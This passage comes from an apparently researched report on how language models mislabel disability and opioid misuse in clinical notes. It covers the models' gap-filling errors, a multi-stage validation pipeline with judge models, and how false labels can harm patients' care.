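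*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) measured this error on a different task. Six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received South Korea's rules for reimbursing cancer drugs and 222 invented cases. A third of the patients were eligible, a third were ineligible, and a third couldn't be classified because one or two required facts were missing. The prompt defined "undeterminable" and offered it as an answer.

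The six models made 235 errors. In 196 of them (83.4%), a model gave a definite answer although a required fact was missing, and 188 of those answers were "eligible". The models got 44% of the undeterminable cases wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the most of these cases (70.3%) and GPT-5.4 the fewest (44.6%). These models are much newer than the ones in the George Mason study, but they often didn't use the option for missing information even though it was clearly defined.

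The 83.4% probably overstates how often the models assumed a missing fact. Some requirements appeared only in a subheading or footnote of the rules, and the models often overlooked them. A model may then have answered "eligible" because it missed the requirement, not because it assumed that the patient met it. This suggests that a codebook should put every condition next to the label it applies to. A prompt that explained the structure of the rules and told the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

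The cases were also short lists of facts, not clinical notes, and the insurer's standard was strict. Seo and colleagues point out that when a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may reasonably assume the patient had none. A reimbursement reviewer has to treat the same gap as missing evidence. A codebook for sensitive labels should say which reading applies.

One way to detect gap-filling is to delete a necessary fact from a note and see whether the model changes its answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did this with medical exam questions in *Knowing When to Abstain*. An explicit option to abstain had more effect than examples or step-by-step prompts, but models still used it too rarely. In a sample that people reviewed, the model abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where the reviewers thought it should. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, in which the model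 abstained in 5 of those 38 cases.

Training models to reason may make this worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that such training reduced performance on abstention by 24% on average. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity can be used to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when the models answer both. Most of this work used general questions, and the models are now old.

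#### GPT-5.1 and "not assessable"

GPT-5.1 often made the opposite error in a psychiatric test. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) used three interviews with a trained simulated patient. For each interview, the model rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or "not assessable", and a panel of three senior psychiatrists provided the reference ratings.

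GPT-5.1 made 84 errors in 300 ratings. In 37 of them, it chose "not assessable" for a symptom that the experts had rated as absent (28) or present (nine). In another 33, it gave a definite rating where the experts had found too little information, including ten false "present" ratings.

Part of GPT-5.1's excess caution came from the test, because the model read transcripts while the experts watched videos, and a transcript can't show restlessness or a blank expression. Even on symptoms that didn't depend on observation, the model chose "not assessable" for 19.4% of ratings, compared with 11.4% for the most common answers of 108 clinicians. The prompt's instructions to rely only on the text and not to interpret beyond the definitions may have contributed.

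The clinicians filled gaps more often than the model did. Their most common answers contained 69 errors, 44 of which were definite ratings for symptoms the experts considered not assessable. A reference standard made by clinicians could therefore contain the same kind of error that a project is trying to remove from the model's output.

### An output format for a walker and a prescription

The format below addresses the five causes by using a separate question for each fact. It uses two invented sentences about one patient: "Has used a walker since her fall in March" and "Takes oxycodone 5 mg at night for back pain, prescribed by her surgeon."

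| Question | Answer | Evidence span | Who | When | Prescribed | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an assistive device? | yes | "Has used a walker" | patient | since March | not applicable | stated |
| Difficulty walking? | yes | "Has used a walker" | patient | since March | not applicable | inferred |
| Lasting disability? | not stated | none | | | | |
| Takes an opioid? | yes | "Takes oxycodone 5 mg at night" | patient | current | yes | stated |
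| Opioid misuse? | not stated | none | | | | |
| Opioid use disorder? | not stated | none | | | | |

The prompt should tell the model to answer "no" only when the note rules something out, as in "denies taking extra tablets", and "not stated" when the note gives no answer. It should also tell the model not to infer misuse or a use disorder from a prescription alone. A team that doesn't count a walker as evidence of difficulty walking can change the second row's answer to "not stated".

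Researchers have tested parts of this format, but apparently not the whole. The best evidence is for the "not stated" option, which greatly helped GPT-4 Turbo in Kaster's study, though the reimbursement results show that models may still ignore it. Missed cases were rare in the reimbursement test, since the models answered "undeterminable" in at most 19 of 888 answers to cases with enough information. They were more common in the psychiatric test, where GPT-5.1 missed nine symptoms that were present.

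Evidence spans make errors easier to find but don't prevent them. GPT-5.2, for example, quoted "No ataxia" as evidence of ataxia. The prompt in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* has the model list quotations about a diagnosis separately from quotations about its medications. With separate lists, software can find every diagnosis supported only by a medication and either filter it out or pass it to a judge model. It is unknown whether separate lists also reduce false labels.

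Models do make the errors that the "who" and "when" fields are meant to prevent. In *irAE-GPT*, a study that used GPT models to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy, 16.9% of the reviewed false positives involved hypothetical or uncertain events, or events that hadn't happened to the patient. In the multiple sclerosis study, the model labeled "Depression in past" as a current symptom, partly because it could answer only "present" or "absent". Neither team compared results with and without the extra fields.

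The evidence for the "prescribed" field is indirect and comes mainly from the Veterans Health Administration's fentanyl models, which had a separate class for prescribed use. The "stated or inferred" field seems untested, and a model may fill it in wrongly, since some unsupported labels still appeared even with the strict prompt at Mass General Brigham.

A rule that discarded inferences instead of marking them could miss many diagnoses. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark built from emergency department records, the text given to the models did not name 57% of the diagnoses that the evidence supported. That figure is probably too high for ordinary extraction, because the benchmark counted a diagnosis as stated only if its full title or all of its main words appeared. Opioid use disorder, for example, would have counted as unstated if the text only used the abbreviation "OUD".

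A hospital can measure this trade-off on its own notes by running the old and new formats on the same expert-labeled sample and counting, for each sensitive label, how many false positives and how many true cases the new format removes. If the new format removes 40 false misuse labels and two correct ones, a clinic that uses the label to offer treatment may still want a person to review the patients who lost it.

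## Checking labels before they are stored

Even with a careful prompt, a model will return some unsupported labels, so a hospital has to check the labels before they reach a patient's record. *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* (Mahbub, Dams and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gives a detailed example. The researchers extracted diagnoses of substance use disorder from 919,783 notes on 178,467 patients and put the results through a series of checks.

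The extraction model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It searched each note for 11 categories of substance, including alcohol, opioids, sedatives and caffeine, and copied out any diagnosis with its severity. It produced 622,551 extractions. Checking each one for a minute would take an expert more than 10,000 hours, so the team began with fast automatic checks and kept the slower ones for labels still in doubt.

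### Prompt calibration

Before the full run, the team compared prompts on 923 notes that an expert had annotated. A prompt with step-by-step reasoning and no examples did best, with an F1 of 0.90, counting partial credit for partly matching text. The score was 0.86 without the reasoning steps and slightly lower still with one or two example notes. The examples came from the notes with the most diagnoses, which may have biased the model toward reporting too many.

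The 0.90 is probably too high, because the team refined the prompts on the same notes it used to score them. A hospital can avoid this by setting aside some annotated notes and testing only the final prompt on them.

### Phrase rules

The first check after extraction compared the copied text with two lists of phrases. The text had to contain at least one phrase from the first list, such as "disorder", "abuse" or the name of a substance, and none from the second, which includes "history", "denies", "rule out" and "mg".

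| Substance | Extractions | Removed by phrase rules | Removed by similarity check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 63,123 | 14,123 | 1,057 | 24% |
| Sedatives, including benzodiazepines | 10,671 | 3,086 | 782 | 36% |
| Alcohol | 261,037 | 29,692 | 1,708 | 12% |
| Cocaine | 65,796 | 4,066 | 1,025 | 8% |
| All 11 categories | 622,551 | 81,368 | 9,457 | 14.59% |

The rules removed a much larger share of the labels for opioids and sedatives, which doctors often prescribe, than for cocaine. Some of the removed text was probably about medication. For example, the false misuse label in the invented surgical note was based on "Oxycodone 5 mg at night", which the rules would reject because it contains "mg".

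But the result can depend on how much of a sentence the model copies. In the Synth-SBDH study, GPT-4's evidence for substance abuse was "prescribed opioids". This would probably pass, since it names a substance and contains no forbidden phrase. The rules would have rejected "has been prescribed opioids", because "has been" is on the second list.

The rules can also delete correct labels. The lists contain fragments such as "sev" and "diag", so the software apparently matches parts of words. If so, the forbidden phrase "ago" would also match "agonist", and the rules would delete "opioid use disorder, severe, on agonist therapy", a current diagnosis in a patient taking methadone or buprenorphine. Errors like this may account for part of the high opioid figure. The paper doesn't report how many of the removed labels were correct, so the 24% is not an error rate. The team accepted some missed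 diagnoses because it considered false ones more harmful.

### Similarity to the source text

The team next checked for text that the model had made up. Software converted the copied text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for every stretch of the note that was the same length, moving one character at a time, and kept the highest similarity score between the copied text and any stretch. The team rejected any copied text whose score was below 0.65.

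This check removed 1,057 of the 49,000 opioid labels that had passed the phrase rules, or about 2%. The exact threshold made little difference, since 0.50 would have removed 824 labels and 0.70 would have removed 1,326. Many of the invented labels, especially for rarer substances, came from notes with almost no content, such as "consult completed". The model sometimes returned a diagnosis for every substance when given such a note. A hospital could prevent many of these errors by not sending near-empty notes to the model.

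A high similarity score shows that the words are in the note, but not that they mean misuse. "Opioid dependence" gets a perfect score whether the doctor meant addiction or physical dependence. If a note says "denies opioid use disorder" and the model copies only the last three words, the score is also perfect. The phrase rules would miss this error too, because they are applied only to the copied words.

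The team had already seen a similar problem with an older model, Flan-T5. In *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes*, Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2025) tested it on notes annotated by a clinical psychologist and reviewed 55 of its errors. In some, the model had treated diagnoses from old problem lists as current. One such note listed "cannabis abuse" after the words "previous encounters problem list includes". Another note recorded alcohol use disorder of unspecified severity and severe cocaine use disorder, and the model returned "severe alcohol use disorder".

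Both kinds of error could pass the phrase rules and the similarity check, since all the words are in the note. To catch them, software would need to check the rest of the sentence and the heading above it, which are likely to contain words such as "previous", "denies" and "as prescribed".

### Comparison with diagnosis codes

The team then compared the remaining labels with the diagnosis codes from the same visit. For opioids, labels and codes agreed in 91.93% of visits, counting visits with neither as agreement. Agreement for inhalants was 99.91%, but only 0.07% of patients had an inhalant code, so a model that never reported inhalants would have done about as well.

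The team sent a note to a judge model only when its label had no matching diagnosis code. This is a weakness for opioids because the codes are often wrong. Arbino's *Validity of International Classification of Diseases Diagnostic Codes* describes a VA study led by Pooja Lagisetty that reviewed the charts of 520 veterans with codes for opioid use, dependence or abuse. Just under 60% had a high likelihood of opioid use disorder, while nearly 20% were taking prescribed opioids with no sign of misuse. At University of Florida Health, Lyu and colleagues found that diagnosis codes for the disorder had a positive predictive value of only 0.466.

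Scherrer, Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Validating opioid use disorder diagnoses in administrative data*, suggest that clinicians may use dependence codes to record physical dependence. They also point out that Lagisetty's reviewers read only four months of each chart, although the symptoms can be spread over a year. So some of the codes the reviewers couldn't confirm may have been right.

If a doctor uses both the phrase and the code for physical dependence, the model's false label will match the code and can reach the database without further review. For opioids and benzodiazepines, a hospital should therefore review a sample of the labels that match a code as well as those that don't.

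### The judge model

A judge model is a second language model that checks the labels of the first. The VA team used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as the judge for 80,006 notes. The judge received each note with its label, checked whether the note supported the label, and gave a correction with evidence if it did not.

The judge was larger than the extraction model and came from a different company, which reduces the risk that both make the same mistakes. A model that reviews its own labels, as GPT-4 did in the Synth-SBDH study, can repeat the mistakes it made when labeling. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that two models from the same family can also share mistakes.

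The judge approved about 81% of the opioid labels it reviewed and 77% of all labels. These figures are the published exact-match F1 scores, which amount to approval rates here because an approved label scores 1 and a corrected one scores 0. In many of the errors, the extraction model had treated template text or a patient's own account of their history as a diagnosis. In others, it had inferred a diagnosis from a description such as "heavy drinker".

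Judge models can get the same distinctions wrong. Li and colleagues describe work on diagnosis coding in which judges mishandled historical conditions and so overrated the model they were checking. A judge might therefore approve a diagnosis from an old problem list.

#### Checking the judge against an expert

A clinical psychologist reviewed a random sample of 100 of the judge's notes. The psychologist and the judge agreed on 87.67% of the labels without a matching code, which would be consistent with 128 of 146 labels. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 92%.

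This is slightly above the median of 83% that Li and colleagues found in 13 studies, where agreement ranged from 66% to 96%. But raw agreement overstates how well a judge performs when most labels are correct. The extraction model's exact-match score against the expert was 0.775, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the expert on roughly 78% of the labels. The VA team also reported a Gwet's AC1 of 0.80, which corrects for chance agreement.

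On the same 100 notes, with credit for partial matches, the extraction model's F1 was 0.82 with the judge as the reference and 0.78 with the expert as the reference. A team that had only the judge's score would have overestimated its model's F1 by about four points.

For opioids, the expert and the judge agreed on 92% of the notes, but this includes notes in which neither found an opioid diagnosis. The paper doesn't report their agreement on disputed opioid labels alone, and it relies on a single expert. Still, of the 49 studies reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human expert to check the judge and 21 used between one and four.

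#### Correcting the judge's score

A hospital can correct the judge's approval rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

> share of labels that are correct = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct labels that the judge approves, and specificity is the share of false labels that it rejects. Both are measured on a sample of labels that people have checked. Suppose the judge approves 81% of opioid labels and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% on the sample. The estimated share of correct labels is (0.81 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 75%. If the sample contained 100 correct and 100 false labels, the margin of error would be roughly seven percentage points either way.

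The correction improves the estimate for the whole set but doesn't show which labels are false. It can also mislead if the sample contains different kinds of error from the whole set. For example, a judge may reliably reject "heavy drinker" as evidence of a disorder but still approve a misuse label based on a pain prescription. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one such sample to compare two extraction models, because the corrected scores can favor the worse model with high apparent confidence.

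### Prediction of later treatment

Finally, the VA team tested whether the labels from January 2023 predicted which patients would receive specialist addiction care from February to April. About 29% of the patients received it. The team measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who received care has a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.76 with diagnosis codes, 0.80 with the model's labels and 0.84 with both.

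The labels contain useful information, but this doesn't prove that any single one is right. A set of labels can predict treatment well on average even if hundreds of pain patients who never misused a drug are labeled as misusing one. A false diagnosis in a note could also lead to a referral, which would then appear to confirm the diagnosis.

The comparison with codes was also uneven, because the codes entered the prediction as a yes or no for each group of substances, while the labels entered as text, including words such as "severe" or "in remission". Some of the labels' advantage may come from this extra detail, not from better identification of who has a disorder. The team reported no separate result for opioids.

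### Patients missing from the study

Every note came from a visit with a diagnosis code for a substance-related condition. The notes therefore largely leave out people who take opioids for pain and have no such diagnosis, the patients most at risk from the error described here. Some pain patients would have been included because of another substance-related diagnosis, such as nicotine dependence, but the paper doesn't count how many.

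If a hospital ran the same pipeline on all its patients, the extraction model would read far more notes about ordinary prescriptions. The share of labels that the rules removed and the judge's approval rate might then change. The Florida study, whose patients all had some sign of opioid exposure, is a better guide here. About three in ten positive labels from its best method were wrong.

### Errors in the reference standard

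When a model and a reference standard disagree, the reference may be wrong. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (Afshar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) tested an older kind of neural network on 56,227 hospital stays at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The reference was a drug-use questionnaire that staff gave patients, and it identified opioid misuse in 628 stays.

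The classifier missed 10 of those and flagged 1,081 others, which counted as false positives. A trained reviewer then read the charts and judged 533 of the 1,081 to be at least probable misuse. Patients may have hidden their drug use from the person giving the questionnaire but told their doctor.

However, the chart review rated only 99 cases as definite and 21 as highly probable. The other 413 were rated "probable", a grade a patient could receive for past misuse alone, or for taking a prescribed opioid while misusing another drug. If the label is supposed to mean current opioid misuse, many of those 413 could still be false positives.

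The classifier's positive predictive value depends heavily on which of these cases count:

| Cases counted as opioid misuse | Approximate positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| Identified by the questionnaire | 37% |
| Questionnaire, plus definite on chart review | 42% |
| Questionnaire, plus at least probable on chart review | 68% |

Afshar and colleagues also adjusted the classifier for the low rate of misuse at Rush. Measured against the questionnaire, its positive predictive value rose to 72%, while its sensitivity fell from 98% to 81%.

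As in the Sydney study, the reviewer checked only cases where the classifier and the questionnaire disagreed, and so couldn't find cases where both were wrong. A fair review should include a random sample of cases where they agreed, and record current misuse, past misuse and suspected misuse separately.

Chart review can't settle every case, because a false statement in a note can mislead the reviewer as easily as it can mislead the model. Scherrer and colleagues propose structured diagnostic interviews with patients as the best reference for opioid use disorder. Interviews are expensive, but a hospital could use them for a small sample of patients whose charts are unclear.

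### A test set for devices and prescriptions

A hospital can test for the two errors by collecting notes that are likely to cause them. One group of notes should mention an assistive device but no disability as the codebook defines it, such as crutches for a sprained ankle, a walker that the patient never used or a husband's guide dog. A second group should mention a prescribed opioid or benzodiazepine but no misuse, such as morphine for cancer pain or diazepam for seizures. Some notes in the second group should also describe patients who drink or smoke, since mentions of alcohol and tobacco can prompt false drug labels.

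Staff should find the notes through medication lists and mentions of devices rather than through the model's labels, because they couldn't calculate a false positive rate from only the notes the model had flagged. Two reviewers should then read each chart without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The set should include only one note per patient so that copied text isn't counted several times.

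The number of notes depends on the error rate the hospital can accept. If 500 of 10,000 patients prescribed opioids misuse them and the model finds 450 of those patients, 49% of its misuse labels would be correct at a false positive rate of 5%, and 83% at a rate of 1%.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of false labels is below 1%, the hospital must check 299 notes and find no false labels. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. The hospital needs 473 notes in total to support the same claim if it finds one false label, and 628 if it finds two. It should choose the number of notes in advance, because adding notes until the result looks good weakens the test.

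The set also needs true cases, to show how many the model misses. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs 139 true cases. The formula is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², rounded up. Rounded to convenient numbers, the whole set would look like this:

| Group | Notes | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Device, no disability | 300 | false disability labels |
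| Prescribed opioid or benzodiazepine, no misuse | 300 | false misuse labels |
| Documented disability | 140 | missed disability labels |
| Documented misuse | 140 | missed misuse labels |

If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every note, these 880 notes would take them about 290 hours in total. The hospital would have to start with more notes, because some charts won't allow a clear answer. If the share of unclear charts were the same as in the Florida study (47 of 300), the hospital would need about 356 candidate charts to get 300 clear ones, and more if some turned out to describe misuse. The unclear charts are worth keeping as a separate group, since a definite "yes" from the model would be unsupported there too.

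The set is too small to compare groups of patients in detail. The hospital would need about 430 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% for women and 10% for men.

Staff can also test the judge model on the same notes. They attach a false "misuse: yes" label to each of the 300 prescription notes and count how many the judge approves. The share it rejects is its specificity for the error that matters most here, and the hospital can use that figure in the correction formula. If the judge approves 60 of the 300, its specificity is 80%.

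Staff who write the prompt shouldn't see the test notes, and the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the codebook. Li and colleagues also suggest a "silent" trial for judge models, in which the software runs on current patients' notes but clinicians don't see the results. A silent trial of the whole pipeline would show how many labels need human review each day and whether the hospital has enough staff to review them.

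## What a false label does to care, and who bears it

If no check catches the false label from the invented surgical note, "substance misuse: yes, current", and a busy clinician accepts it onto the problem list, it can reach people who never read the original note and software that never processed it.

New notes can repeat an old problem list, and a model may then mistake a past entry for a current diagnosis, as Flan-T5 did with the VA's notes. Copying also makes a false label harder to catch. A reviewer could trace the original label to "Oxycodone 5 mg at night" and reject it because the surgeon never mentioned misuse. But if a later note contains the words "substance misuse", a model can quote them and correctly mark the label as stated, and a judge model that sees only that note has no evidence against it. Three such notes would seem to be three separate observations, though all of them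 come from one misreading.

Experiments have tested how clinicians and models react to damaging text in the charts of invented patients. Each experiment tests one step in the path from a model's false label to a changed treatment, and none follows a real patient through the whole path.

### How clinicians react to a loaded note

Researchers at a large urban medical center randomly gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) one of two chart notes. Both notes gave the same medical facts about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who comes to the emergency department in severe pain. In the neutral note he "still has 10/10 pain", while in the other he is "insisting" on it and is also called "narcotic dependent".

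Readers of the loaded note had more negative attitudes toward the patient. They averaged 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, where lower scores are more negative, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment, which the researchers scored from 2 to 7 for intensity. Scores averaged 4.7 after the loaded note and 5.3 after the neutral one. The journal corrected these figures in October 2018, so some citations give different ones.

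Many readers noticed the tone. Only 45% of those who read the loaded note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude toward the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. The published results don't show whether the residents who noticed the bias also resisted it. A database row that contains only "substance misuse: yes" has no tone to notice, so a reader may find it harder to discount.

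The two notes differed in about 20 places, and none of the differences was a false diagnosis. A single false label might have a smaller effect because it is only one difference, or a larger one because it looks like an established fact.

The name of the label can matter too. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, cite evidence that clinicians have worse attitudes toward a patient described as a "substance abuser" than toward one described as having a "substance use disorder", and are less likely to treat that patient appropriately. In the intensive care notes they studied, the most frequent stigmatizing phrases included "alcohol abuse" and "polysubstance abuse". A field called "substance abuse", as in the Synth-SBDH codebook, would put similar wording in a chart even when the label is correct.

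Sethi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to find stigmatizing language in notes so that clinicians could reconsider it. On a Wisconsin test set in which half the notes contained such language, the model's F1, averaged over notes with and without it, was 0.978. On all 288,130 Wisconsin notes, of which only 0.72% contained it, the average fell to 0.759. Notes without stigmatizing language are easy to classify, so the F1 for notes with it must have been only a little above 0.5. If the model still found nearly all of those notes, only about one in three of its flags was correct. The model also detects stigmatizing wording, not false diagnoses, so it could miss a politely worded but false "opioid use disorder".

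### What physicians assume about disabled patients

Surveys and focus groups suggest how a disability label might affect a patient's care. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 practicing US physicians for *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*. Of these, 82.4% said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care. *Impairment and Disability Identity and Perceptions of Trust, Respect, and Fairness* reports that, in the same survey, 35.8% knew little or nothing about their duties under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

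Lagu, Haywood and colleagues (2022) held three focus groups with physicians for *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’*. Some physicians said they had tried to discharge disabled people from their practices, for reasons such as the demands of the law and poor payment for accommodations. Three focus groups are too few to show how common this is.

A physician who expects a disabled patient to have a poor quality of life might recommend less treatment. People with disabilities are less likely to receive definitive treatment for breast cancer, but that gap has several possible causes, including cost and transportation, and it concerns people who really are disabled. It is an inference that patients falsely labeled as disabled would also receive less treatment.

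A false disability label is also easier to disprove than a false misuse label. A doctor who sees the man with the hip replacement walk into the room without his walker will probably doubt the entry. The false label is more dangerous when someone makes a decision from the chart alone, such as when a specialist's office decides which referrals to accept. But a doctor can't tell by looking at the man that he takes his oxycodone as prescribed, and one who already suspects misuse may not believe him if he says so.

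### How other models react to the same chart

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on notes with and without stigmatizing language. The sickle cell case offered the same four choices of pain medicine as the earlier experiment with students and residents, which two of the researchers had also worked on. The other cases described three invented patients, one with knee pain and obesity, one with cirrhosis and one with fibromyalgia.

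For each case, clinical experts wrote a neutral note and up to 21 loaded replacements for its words, phrases or sentences. Seven cast doubt on the patient's account, seven blamed the patient and seven were derogatory. The team varied the number and type of replacements and the patient's demographic details, which gave 1,920 queries per model for each case. The least responsive treatment choice scored 0 points, the two middle choices 50 each and the most comprehensive 100.

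All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes contained loaded language. A single loaded sentence caused a statistically significant shift, and more sentences caused a larger one. Expressions of doubt lowered treatment scores most. The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's race, gender or age. Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease, but scores on a separate scale of attitudes toward the patient fell most for sickle cell disease.

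One of the ten questions on the attitude scale is how likely the patient is to abuse drugs. The main results combine all ten answers, so they don't show how much each one changed. If the answer about drug abuse contributed to the drop, the models treated loaded wording as evidence of misuse, and a hospital could get a new false label from a note with no false facts.

The experiment tested only differences in wording, though, while a false label adds a false fact. One loaded phrase, "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and its neutral counterpart, "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", both suggest that the patient takes more than the prescribed dose. To measure the effect of a false label, researchers would have to compare a note about a patient who takes oxycodone as directed with the same note plus "opioid misuse" on the problem list.

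The scoring also counts more care as better. The knee patient's top-scoring option was an MRI scan plus a referral to a surgeon, which some patients don't need. A lower score therefore shows that the wording changed the decision, which is worrying in itself, but it doesn't always mean the decision was worse.

The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When the team increased reasoning on the most affected model for each case, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. Asking the model to rewrite the note in neutral language first worked less well. A hospital therefore can't count on a warning in the prompt to neutralize a damaging entry. Keeping unverified labels out of the text that other models receive is safer.

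Mentioning a disability can also prompt models to guess other facts about a person. In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) had eight open models guess the gender, income, education and background of people from customer-style questions. Models of 70 billion parameters or more gave a definite guess in 81.9% of cases when the question mentioned no disability and 89.9% when it did. Llama 3.3 70B guessed "male" for only 15.3% of questions that mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder, although the models generally leaned toward "male" without such a mention.

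The prompt told the models to choose one option for each attribute, which encouraged guessing, and the questions weren't clinical notes. But hospitals also extract income and education as social determinants. If a model responded to a chart the same way, a false disability label could lead to a false label about income or education.

### Opioid risk scores as a precedent

Disputes over opioid risk scores, which don't come from language models, show what can happen when a label of this kind reaches prescribing decisions. The best-known system, Bamboo Health's NarxCare, draws on state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs and shows doctors and pharmacists three-digit scores for each patient. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 US prescription monitoring programs have adopted NarxCare.

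*Dosing Discrimination*, a legal critique, describes how the makers of risk-scoring software choose facts about prescriptions as proxies for misuse and overdose risk. A language model makes a similar inference when it labels a pain prescription as misuse. The critique also says that Bamboo Health draws on court records and histories of sexual trauma, but what data its scores use is disputed. Axios corrected its 2023 article *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* on this point after the company commented.

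The scores are meant to inform decisions about which treatment a patient gets and whether a pharmacist dispenses an opioid. *Automated opioid risk scores* argues that they cause epistemic injustice, a philosophical term for wronging people by giving too little weight to what they know. Patients know how much pain they are in and how they take their tablets, but they can't inspect the proprietary calculation that contradicts them.

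KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a 34-year-old woman named Amirault, who has chronic pain from several conditions. She says a nurse practitioner told her at a hospital visit in August 2022 that her Narx Score was so high that he couldn't give her any narcotics. Clinicians had denied her the opioid Percocet before, but without mentioning a score. Her account doesn't show whether the score misjudged her. A patient falsely labeled by a language model might never learn that the label was a reason for a refusal, since clinicians who turn down a request seldom list every entry that influenced the decision.

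In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take NarxCare off the market, arguing that the software had denied patients access to treatment they might need. Inside Health Policy reports that the FDA refused because a citizen petition can't lead to enforcement action, but said it would investigate. The refusal therefore didn't address whether the scores are accurate or harmful. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, few systems that estimate overdose risk have been validated.

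Better figures exist for a risk score from Epic, the electronic record company. Anson, in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, reports on a study led by Stephanie Hooker of HealthPartners Institute, which followed more than 700,000 primary care patients for a year:

| | Overdose or opioid use disorder | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
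| Low risk | 2,177 | 699,922 | 702,099 |

Only 7% of the patients flagged as high risk went on to have an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The score also missed 92.2% of the patients who did (2,177 of 2,362). Anson's article gives 92.2% as the false positive rate, but that rate was about 0.35% (2,480 of 702,402). Even at that low rate, 2,480 people had a false alarm in their charts.

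A prediction that doesn't come true differs from a false statement about the present. Some flagged patients may have avoided an overdose because a doctor saw the score and acted. Doctors who saw "high risk" could also have looked harder for a use disorder and diagnosed one more readily, making the score appear correct.

The pain specialist Lynn Webster told Anson that overestimated risk may lead doctors to force patients off opioids or abandon them, which could increase the risk of overdose. He also warned that a proprietary label in the chart can acquire "false authority". Webster isn't neutral, since he is a senior fellow at the organization that filed the petition. The same worry applies to a label from a language model, because a doctor may take "opioid misuse" for a colleague's diagnosis if the chart doesn't show where it came from.

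### Who receives the false labels

Patients are at risk of a false label when their notes contain a misleading cue, such as a pain prescription that a model could mistake for misuse or a walker it could mistake for a sign of disability. An error rate calculated over all patients includes many whose notes contain no such cue, so it understates the risk for those whose notes do.

Take the totals from the Sydney study, in which Llama 3.3 falsely labeled 30 of the 845 patients without prescription opioid misuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 of the 845 took prescribed opioids and that all 30 false labels fell on them:

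| Patients without misuse | Number | False labels | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take prescribed opioids | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Take no opioids | 695 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 845 | 30 | 3.6% |

A hospital that reported only the 3.6% would give its pain patients a figure less than a fifth of their actual risk. The number of patients who took an opioid in this example is invented, but the example is close to what happened in Sydney, where 27 of the 30 summaries mentioned an opioid for pain.

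The cue is also more common in some groups than in others. Suppose the model mislabels 20% of opioid takers, whatever their age, and no one else. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones take opioids, then 6% of older patients and 2% of younger ones get a false label. An auditor who compared the age groups would find this threefold gap and might blame age bias in the model. The gap disappears among opioid takers, so an auditor who looked only at them might call the model fair. The hospital needs both comparisons to see who is affected and to help explain why.

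People with long illnesses face a further disadvantage because the cue, a listed opioid, appears in many of their notes. If one flagged note is enough to label a patient, each of those notes gives the model another chance to mislabel them.

*A Review of Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict Persistent Postoperative Opioid Use* recommends that developers of opioid models report error rates for different social groups. Developers who draw labels from notes should also report error rates for patients whose notes contain the cue. The Sydney study reports neither set of rates for its false opioid labels.

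#### The same pain with a different patient

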